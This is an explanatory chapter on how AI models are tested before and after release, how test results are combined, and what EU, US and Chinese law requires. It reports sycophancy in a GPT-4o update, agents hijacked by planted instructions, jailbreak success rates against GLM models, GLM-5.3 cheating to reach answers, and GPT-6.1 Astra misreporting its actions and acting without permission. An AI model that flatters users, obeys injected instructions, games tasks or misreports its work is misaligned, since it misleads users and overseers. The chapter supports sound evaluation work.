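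Some effects build up over many conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The company later said that its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. It also said that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had made the flattery worse in some cases. A test that starts every conversation afresh would miss that effect.

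Released systems also interact with other systems. An AI agent that reads a user's email also reads whatever strangers send, including instructions meant to hijack it. Testers can fill a simulated inbox with such messages, but a real inbox receives new ones every day, some from other companies' agents.

### Who holds the evidence

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has the fullest record of how people use it, and decides what to search for in that record and what to publish. Automated searches mostly find the kinds of failure their designers expected, so a developer should also read some conversations chosen at random. For jAImes, the German Parkinson's chatbot, neurologists confirmed five critical events among the flagged conversations. They also checked a random sample of the roughly 1,800 conversations that the automated assessor had rated good, and found a 4% error rate.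 That suggests roughly 70 more critical errors, with a 95% range of about 20 to 180. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but flagging alone seems to have missed most of the critical errors.

Incident reports come from users, deployers and victims, who first have to notice that something went wrong. After Anthropic's models entered other companies' systems, the companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed. Whoever receives a report decides what happens next, except where the law requires disclosure.

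A developer that pays for reports of flaws decides which flaws qualify. Anthropic's bounties for getting past its biological weapons filters attract people who are good at bypassing filters, and are unlikely to bring in reports of other flaws, such as bad advice about pensions.

Independent researchers choose their own questions, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with ChatGPT Health. Without usage records, they can show that a failure happens but not how often users encounter it. Government institutes have the same limitation when they test a public model without its developer's help.

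### Counts and rates

In January, users of a chatbot have 10 million conversations and report 20 dangerous answers. In June, they have 40 million conversations and report 40. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1 per million conversations.

The rate is the better guide to whether the chatbot has improved. The number of people who need help has doubled, which the count shows better than the rate does.

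Even the rate can mislead if people's reporting habits change. Suppose users reported one dangerous answer in ten in January, and one in five in June because the developer had added a reporting button. In that case, there were 200 dangerous answers in each month, and the true rate fell from 20 per million to 5 per million, a much larger drop than in the reported rate. Conversations are a reasonable unit for a chatbot, but one agent may work for a minute and another for a day, so hours or actions would be a fairer basis for comparing agents.

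Records that companies keep to comply with a rule often list incidents but not how many times the system was used. Lin and colleagues cite a US order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order serves its purpose of helping the road safety agency notice crashes. But the reports don't adjust for distance driven, so a company with a large fleet may look dangerous because its cars drive more. Several reports may also describe the same crash, early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and some companies can learn more about their crashes than others.

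The operator usually has the missing figures. The study of Waymo's 7.14 million miles could compare crashes with distance driven because it used the company's mileage data. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude operators from such studies, because many would be impossible without them. They ask operators to disclose how they collected the data and chose the comparison, and want independent researchers to repeat the analysis where possible. They also recommend deciding what to record before deployment, because the information may be impossible to recover later.

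A regulator or customer that asks for incident reports on an AI system should also ask how many times the system was used over the same period, broken down by version and type of use. A developer might consider its usage figures commercially sensitive, but it could give them to a regulator in confidence.

### When to test again

| Change | Who is placed to notice it first | Why earlier results may no longer hold |
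|---|---|---|
| An update to the model or its filters | The developer; a deployer only if the developer announces it or the deployer repeats its own tests | The new version may have different abilities and faults |
| New tools or data | Whoever connects them, usually the deployer | A wrong answer may become a wrong action |
| Wider access | Whoever grants it | New users ask different questions, and more of them may be attackers |
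| A better elicitation method | Outside evaluators, researchers and government institutes | The earlier score may have been too low |
| A serious incident | Victims, users and deployers; the developer, if its monitoring works | The earlier tests missed something |

Even an update that sounds minor can matter. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). In July, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had judged GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's more powerful Mythos Preview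 could. Anyone who relied on the GLM-5.2 test because the base model hadn't changed would have underestimated GLM-5.3.

Better elicitation is easier to overlook because the model stays the same. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. A difference of that size hardly matters for school mathematics, but it could push a model over a threshold for a dangerous ability.

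The party that notices a change often can't run the test that the change requires. A hospital that connects a chatbot to its prescription system may have nobody who can test the combined system by attacking it, and a researcher who discovers a new jailbreak can't examine the developer's logs. Contracts and release plans should therefore state who must tell whom about a change, and how soon.

### US government tests of Chinese models

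Testers can download open-weight models and examine them without the developer's cooperation. The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. There is little other public evidence about many of these models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result, and only nine had one by launch, though the companies may have run tests that they did not publish.

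| Model | Results published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark, and much easier to hijack |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Better than earlier open-weight models, but below GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models |
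| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | The open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability so far |

Publication was slow at first. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because leaders at the Commerce Department couldn't decide what to do. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of the company's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January by the time the government published its evaluation. The results would have been useful to people downloading the models. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely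 as agents running on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

In 2026, the centre took 31 days to publish results for GLM-5.2 but only seven for Kimi K3. It tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, jointly with the UK institute. The main exercise in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. On another benchmark, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the strongest models did so in about 20 of 41.

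The institutes tested Kimi K3 quickly, before Moonshot had released its weights, and because of how the company hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests. They based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark, so the score is less certain than those of other models. The simulated network also had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so one success in ten attempts is evidence of a threat to small, poorly defended networks.

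CAISI's longer assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), includes results that Z.ai hadn't published. Z.ai had reported nothing on the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to continue on ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. A tester who tried only the openly malicious requests would have overestimated how reliably the model refuses.

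Z.ai had also placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark that CAISI created. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's private tests than its developer's report suggested. A set of private tasks is one of the more useful things a government tester can own, because developers can't train on those tasks.

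CAISI's safeguard comparisons need more careful interpretation, because it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers but tested the US models with the filters that their developers add for the public. In the terms of this reference, it compared a model with several systems. The comparison is fair for someone who plans to download GLM-5.2 but could be unfair to Z.ai's hosted service, and CAISI warns that testing that service might give different results.

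Politics may also affect what gets attention. The Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The evaluation measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, as well as how easily attackers could hijack them. This is a reason to read the measurements separately from the press release, but not much of a reason to doubt them, since anyone with the same weights and enough computing power can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks.

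Others did test GLM-5.3, including Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They reported that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The comparison with Claude calls for some caution because Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI had already reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's abilities. In October, the testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks and sometimes broke its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

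### Models that nobody can withdraw

All three assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared after Z.ai released the weights. If testers find a serious fault in a model that runs on a company's servers, the company can change a filter that day, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Before the release, Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

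Safeguards built into a model's weights offer limited protection, because users can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so its safeguard results measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. Testing the model without safeguards is more relevant to deciding whether to release the weights, since some users will run it that way.

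Monitoring is also much weaker. No one sees all the conversations, so no one can calculate a rate of incidents. Download counts are a poor substitute for usage counts, because one copy may serve a single hobbyist while another serves a million customers. People can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that tracing these derived models is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, and that replacing them can take months.

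The last good time to act on a test result is therefore before the weights are released. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before it was due to release the weights, and the British and American institutes published their results four days before that date. Neither institute could have stopped the release. But hosting a model before releasing its weights gives testers a chance to warn the developer while it can still change its mind, although two weeks is a short time for that.

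Downloadable models have advantages for testing too. A deployer can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes, and researchers can examine the same version years later. Downloadable models can also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping.

Keeping the strongest models on company servers gives defenders some time. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity, because GLM-5.3 came about five months after Mythos Preview. Five months is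 close to six, so testing a closed model still gives defenders roughly half a year's notice of what anyone may soon be able to download.

### Protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test a model on a company's servers work under terms of use that may forbid what a safety test involves, such as trying to obtain harmful answers. If they break those terms, they risk losing access and, in the worst case, a lawsuit. A researcher who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can test it without an account that a company could close.

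*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes a legal and a technical commitment for companies to adopt. A company making the legal commitment would not sue or threaten anyone who does research in good faith and follows its published disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the main US anti-hacking law and make no claim under the copyright law that bans breaking technical protections. A company making the technical commitment would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, reinstate any it penalised by mistake, and run an access programme with independent and timely review of research proposals.

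*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also proposes what should happen once a researcher has found a flaw. It recommends a standard reporting form, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The argument for sharing is strong because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and thousands of deployers may have built products on the same model. If a researcher reports a flaw only to the developer, most of those deployers won't learn about it.

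Companies have reasons to hesitate. An attacker trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks much like a researcher testing whether that is possible, and a broad promise could give the attacker an excuse. A report shared among many organisations may leak before anyone fixes the flaw. Staff might also have to sort through thousands of weak reports, many of them now written by AI.

These concerns justify setting conditions more than refusing. The legal commitment covers only people who act in good faith and follow the rules, so a company could still sue an attacker. Account access is harder, particularly in biology, where requiring advance approval is reasonable. A coordinating body could check reports before passing them on and give affected developers time to fix problems before informing anyone else. The weak point of the 2024 draft is that each company writes the rules researchers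 must follow, so a company that wanted to avoid criticism could write narrow ones.

Adoption has been partial. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard legal commitment for AI research that its clients can choose to make. The leading developers agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't report flaws through it. The unpublished US framework of August 2026 has no guidelines for public incident reporting, according to Axios. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models will probably still have to report it to each company separately.

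## Combining results and deciding whether to release

Shortly before a release, a developer may have results from its own staff, an outside evaluator and a government institute. Some of these results will be wrong, and some may contradict each other. Relying on three testers is safer than relying on one, but how much safer depends mostly on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two testers and one hazard

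Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and two testers look for it, each with a 20% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, both testers miss it in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). But an ability that one tester finds hard to bring out is often hard for the other too, so their misses are correlated. When both testers have the same miss rate p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss is p² + ρ × p × (1 − p). With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. Adding the second tester still reduces the chance of missing the ability from 20% to 12%, but the pair misses it three times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

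A third or fourth tester of the same kind may add very little. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if the testers were in effect running the same test for half of all hazards and working independently for the other half. Each extra tester would then reduce misses only in the independent half, so at least 10% of hazards would get past all the testers, however many the developer hired.

Adding a second tester also produces more false alarms. Suppose each tester wrongly reports a hazard in 10% of harmless models. If the developer withholds a model whenever either tester reports a hazard, it will withhold 19% of harmless models (1 − 0.9²), assuming the false alarms are independent. It could instead withhold only the models that both testers flag, but it would then miss more hazards than with a single tester.

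| Rule | Hazards missed, independent | Hazards missed, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Stop if either reports a hazard | 4% | 12% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Stop only if both report a hazard | 36% | 28% | 1% | 5.5% |

The best rule depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless delay. Suppose 100 models in every 1,000 are hazardous. Adding an independent second tester who can also stop a release catches 16 more of them and needlessly delays 81 more harmless models. If the two testers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both numbers halve. In either case, the developer delays about five harmless models for each extra hazardous one it catches. Those delays are easy to justify if the hazard is help with a biological weapon, but hard to justify if it is an irritating tone.

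### Why testers miss the same things

Testers who use the same public benchmark will all miss whatever it leaves out. Two evaluators with access only to a model's public version may both mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Shared assumptions are harder to spot. Involving two organisations did not help when Anthropic and Irregular both overlooked an open internet connection.

Some of the best evidence on shared mistakes comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. This method assumes that programs written independently also fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The result matters for AI testing because a program that gets an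 input wrong is much like a tester who misses a hazard.

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of an older, heavily tested program.

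Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved versions from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university are unlikely to explain them. Some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't always true once a computer rounds its numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several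 of the same mistakes as others.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that ordinary debugging may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Some advocates of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original claim was fairly modest. It concerned one small program, and the researchers said that voting might still be worthwhile.

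*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the language didn't eliminate the shared failures.

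Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average program failed about 173 times, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. A second evaluator probably works similarly, protecting well against a careless first evaluator but much less against a hazard that everybody finds difficult.

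Many testers now use AI models to grade answers, which is another source of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with two graders that return only probabilities and write no reasoning. On the errors that one of these graders, Jev, was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. An error here means a disagreement with human graders, so some of the shared mistakes may be the human graders' own.

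A developer can estimate how much its testers' misses overlap by planting known faults in a copy of the model and having each tester search for them separately. If two testers each miss 10 of 50 faults, and 6 of those faults are missed by both, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and this method won't work for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently when software must be extremely reliable. For rare hazards, it is safer to assume that testers share some misses and to choose testers who work in different ways. For example, one could attack the public product while another reads training records.

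### A broad screen followed by a deep test

No developer has enough experts to test every possible risk in depth. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposed testing in two stages. Developers would first run a very fast automated test that covers many risks and is "biased towards avoiding false negatives", meaning it accepts extra false alarms in order to miss fewer hazards. A more thorough test, probably led by human experts, would then examine whatever the first test flagged. Anthropic wanted tests that wouldn't put small companies at a disadvantage. It didn't suggest error rates, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

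Suppose a developer has 100 risk areas to check, 10 of them hazardous. The screen flags 95% of the hazardous areas (9.5 on average) and 30% of the 90 harmless ones (27), so the experts examine 36.5 areas instead of 100. If their deep test catches 90% of the hazards it examines, it finds 8.55, compared with 9 if they had tested all 100 areas. The screen therefore reduces the expert work by almost two-thirds but causes them to miss about half a hazard more on average.

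A screen with fewer false alarms saves more work, but it may also miss more hazards. The screen in the last row of the table catches 70% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless areas.

| Screen | Areas tested in depth | Hazards found | Hazards found if the deep test were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| Catches 95%, with 30% false alarms | 36.5 | 8.55 | 9.5 |
| Catches 70%, with 10% false alarms | 16 | 6.3 | 7 |

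With the third design, hiring better experts would hardly help, because the screen misses three of the ten hazards and the experts never see them. No later step recovers those misses, but a deep test can correct false alarms, so the screen should err toward flagging too much.

The developer therefore needs to know how often the screen misses a hazard, and can't learn this from the flagged areas. Testing a random sample of the unflagged areas is sensible but slow. In the second design, the 63.5 unflagged areas contain half a hazard on average, so a deep test of ten of them would find one only about 7% of the time. It is faster to plant hazards and count how many the screen flags. If it flags all 60 of 60 planted hazards, its miss rate is probably below 5%, at least for hazards like those.

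Combining a cheap test with an expensive one mainly saves money. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated grading in which a cheap grader decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the cheap graders, so the potential savings were large. But the combination improved on the accuracy of the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with ideal cut-offs chosen in hindsight. When Jev graded first, the gain was small largely because the language models got the same cases wrong.

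### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A screen also can't flag a risk that nobody has put on its list, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model tried to please users, even by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse.

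The update's results on OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, with some checks of how the model handled subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mostly to track its overall progress.

OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users. Such trials measure ratings, preferences between two versions and how much people use the product. The results suggested people liked the new version. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

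Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though it had a reason to describe the warning as vague. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone did call this version too sycophantic. It adds that the version had won the user trial because people came back more often, and that management approved it to prioritise engagement. In both accounts, the experts had doubts and the user trial outweighed them.

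OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company saw that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

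Two of the three results were favourable, but counting them was a poor way to decide. A better way is to estimate how many times more likely each result would be if the update were sycophantic than if it were sound. Multiplying the earlier odds that the update is sycophantic by this number, called a likelihood ratio, gives the new odds.

Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, so the odds start at 1 to 9. Automated tests that don't measure sycophancy are equally likely to give good results for sycophantic and sound updates, so their likelihood ratio is 1. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic update might do well in 90% of user trials and a sound one in 60%, a ratio of 1.5. Expert testers might feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of sound ones, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives 1/9 × 1 × 1.5 × 4 = 2/3, or a 40% chance that the update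 is sycophantic.

These figures are invented, and multiplying the ratios assumes the three results don't influence each other. Still, two good results and one vague complaint can add up to a serious warning. The user trial was especially weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it by the same kind of rating.

OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and changed its process. It promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and said it would give expert testers more weight. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model early and give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their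 known limitations.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at persisting with tasks but worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting. An improvement that users would have liked didn't outweigh these faults, which is consistent with what OpenAI promised in 2025. However, one case can't show how reliably the company keeps that promise.

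### Rules to fix before testing

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give its expert testers' unease about a popular update that was ready to release. Developers, like deployers, should settle such questions before testing.

Each hazard needs its own threshold, with a stated margin of error and a rule for combining results. For the most serious hazards, a report from any one tester should be enough to stop a release. Even a subjective judgement can have a threshold. Suppose five experts try each update separately, and its release is delayed if at least two object. If each expert objects to 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones, this rule delays 91% of the faulty updates and 16% of the sound ones. Those figures assume the experts judge independently, so real results would probably be somewhat worse.

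The rules should also name the people who may delay a release, at least one of whom should not be responsible for launching it. Giving every tester a permanent veto would block too many harmless models. If ten testers each had a 10% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, together they would block 65% of harmless models (1 − 0.9^10). A tester could instead have the right to delay a release for two weeks while others try to reproduce the finding. A named person would then decide, and would have to give written reasons for overruling the tester.

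Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that the developer shouldn't make the final decision on release. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson expects competitors to be tempted to release models that a more careful company would hold back. This is a strong argument for an outside check, but it doesn't show that anybody has the legal power to provide one. A developer still needs internal rules, because many updates will never reach an outside body.

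A test is incomplete if the tester didn't get the agreed access or time, if the developer changed the model afterwards, or if nobody tested for a hazard on the list. The developer should treat an incomplete test as no result, not a pass. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so under this rule the company would have had to test for it or explain in writing why it hadn't.

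Some problems with a test undermine only one of the possible conclusions. When a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access to a simulated network, the model's success became harder to interpret. Failure despite the extra access would have been stronger evidence of safety than an ordinary failure. Likewise, a tester who runs out of time can't give a model a clean result, but any jailbreak already found still counts.

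Testers should write down their conclusions before they see anyone else's. Otherwise a hesitant tester may go along with a confident one, and their two reports will give the developer little more evidence than one. The record of the release decision should list every objection, who overruled it, and why. Averaging the results instead can hide the difference between one report of a grave hazard with four clean results and five reports of mild concerns, which call for different responses.

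The developer can later compare these objections with what happened after release or, for updates it held back, with the results of further tests. After a few dozen updates, it would know roughly how often its experts' unease had pointed to a real fault, and it could replace the invented ratio of 4 with a measured one.

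## Legal duties to test and powers to stop a release

Until recently, a developer that broke its own release rules usually broke no law. Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each company still writes its own framework, and no state official can stop it from releasing a model.

The table compares the main binding rules. In EU law, the "provider" is the company that builds an AI system and sells it under its own name.

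| Rules | Who must test | Who checks | When | Who can stop or withdraw the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer | European Commission; outside evaluators if the developer follows the Code of Practice | Before release and throughout the model's life | European Commission |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | Provider | Usually the provider itself | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
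| EU, AI in regulated products | Manufacturer | Often an outside body, depending on the product | Before sale, from 2 August 2028 | The outside body, by refusing a certificate; national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | The largest developers, under their own frameworks | No outside check required; the state receives reports | By release, with regular reports on internal use | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | The largest developers, under their own frameworks | No outside check required; a state office receives reports | From 1 January 2027 | Nobody |
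| China, generative AI services | The company offering the service | The company or an assessor it hires, then the internet regulator | Before public launch | Internet regulator |

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It requires them to evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on the model, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with two extra years for models already on the market by then.

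Article 55 doesn't require outside testing, and Recital 114 in the Act's preamble allows testing to be internal or independent, "as appropriate". Developers take on a duty to involve outsiders if they sign the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission approved in 2025. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar one already found acceptable, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a proper search.

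Some such exception is probably unavoidable because there are so few experienced evaluators. But the developer runs the search and chooses the evaluator, so the Commission would have to notice if the search was half-hearted. A developer can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

For the first year, the Commission couldn't enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, source code, the infrastructure it runs on and any access the developer's own employees have in order to evaluate it. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what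 the testers did. This is much more than outside evaluators usually get by negotiation.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert, but most people who know how to test these models have recently worked with a developer, so the Commission may have to choose between more experienced testers and more independent ones.

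Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. In urgent cases, it can order a model kept off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Such an order requires a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

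Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, cannot restrict them and can at most impose fines. That claim is hard to reconcile with these provisions. His stronger objection is that a restricted model might remain available on the internet, as any model with downloadable weights would.

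The EU also doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing these models, so the Commission has to spot a problem and act quickly. According to The Next Web, 36 people work in the unit responsible for this. Pisonero Hernández reported, before the powers took effect, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. By September, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies.

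### High-risk systems in the EU

The Act also covers AI systems used where mistakes can do serious harm, such as in screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Most providers of these systems will assess their own compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of a recruitment system does this without an outside body. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do the same only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. Otherwise, they need an assessment by an approved outside body. They can choose which one unless the customer is, for example, a police force or an asylum authority, in which case a public authority does the assessment.

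The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other categories if self-assessment works badly and there are enough assessors. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed under the rules for that product, which often already require an outside assessor.

A provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This rewards providers for planning updates, but it works only if the plan is more specific than "the model will improve over time."

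None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed most of them days before the deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. That is a fair reason, because a company can't easily test against an unfinished standard, but the delay leaves job applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

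Providers may test some high-risk systems on real people before selling them. They need a national authority's approval of their test plan and, in most cases, each participant's informed consent. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the trial can generally go ahead, so an understaffed authority may approve a plan by default without reading it.

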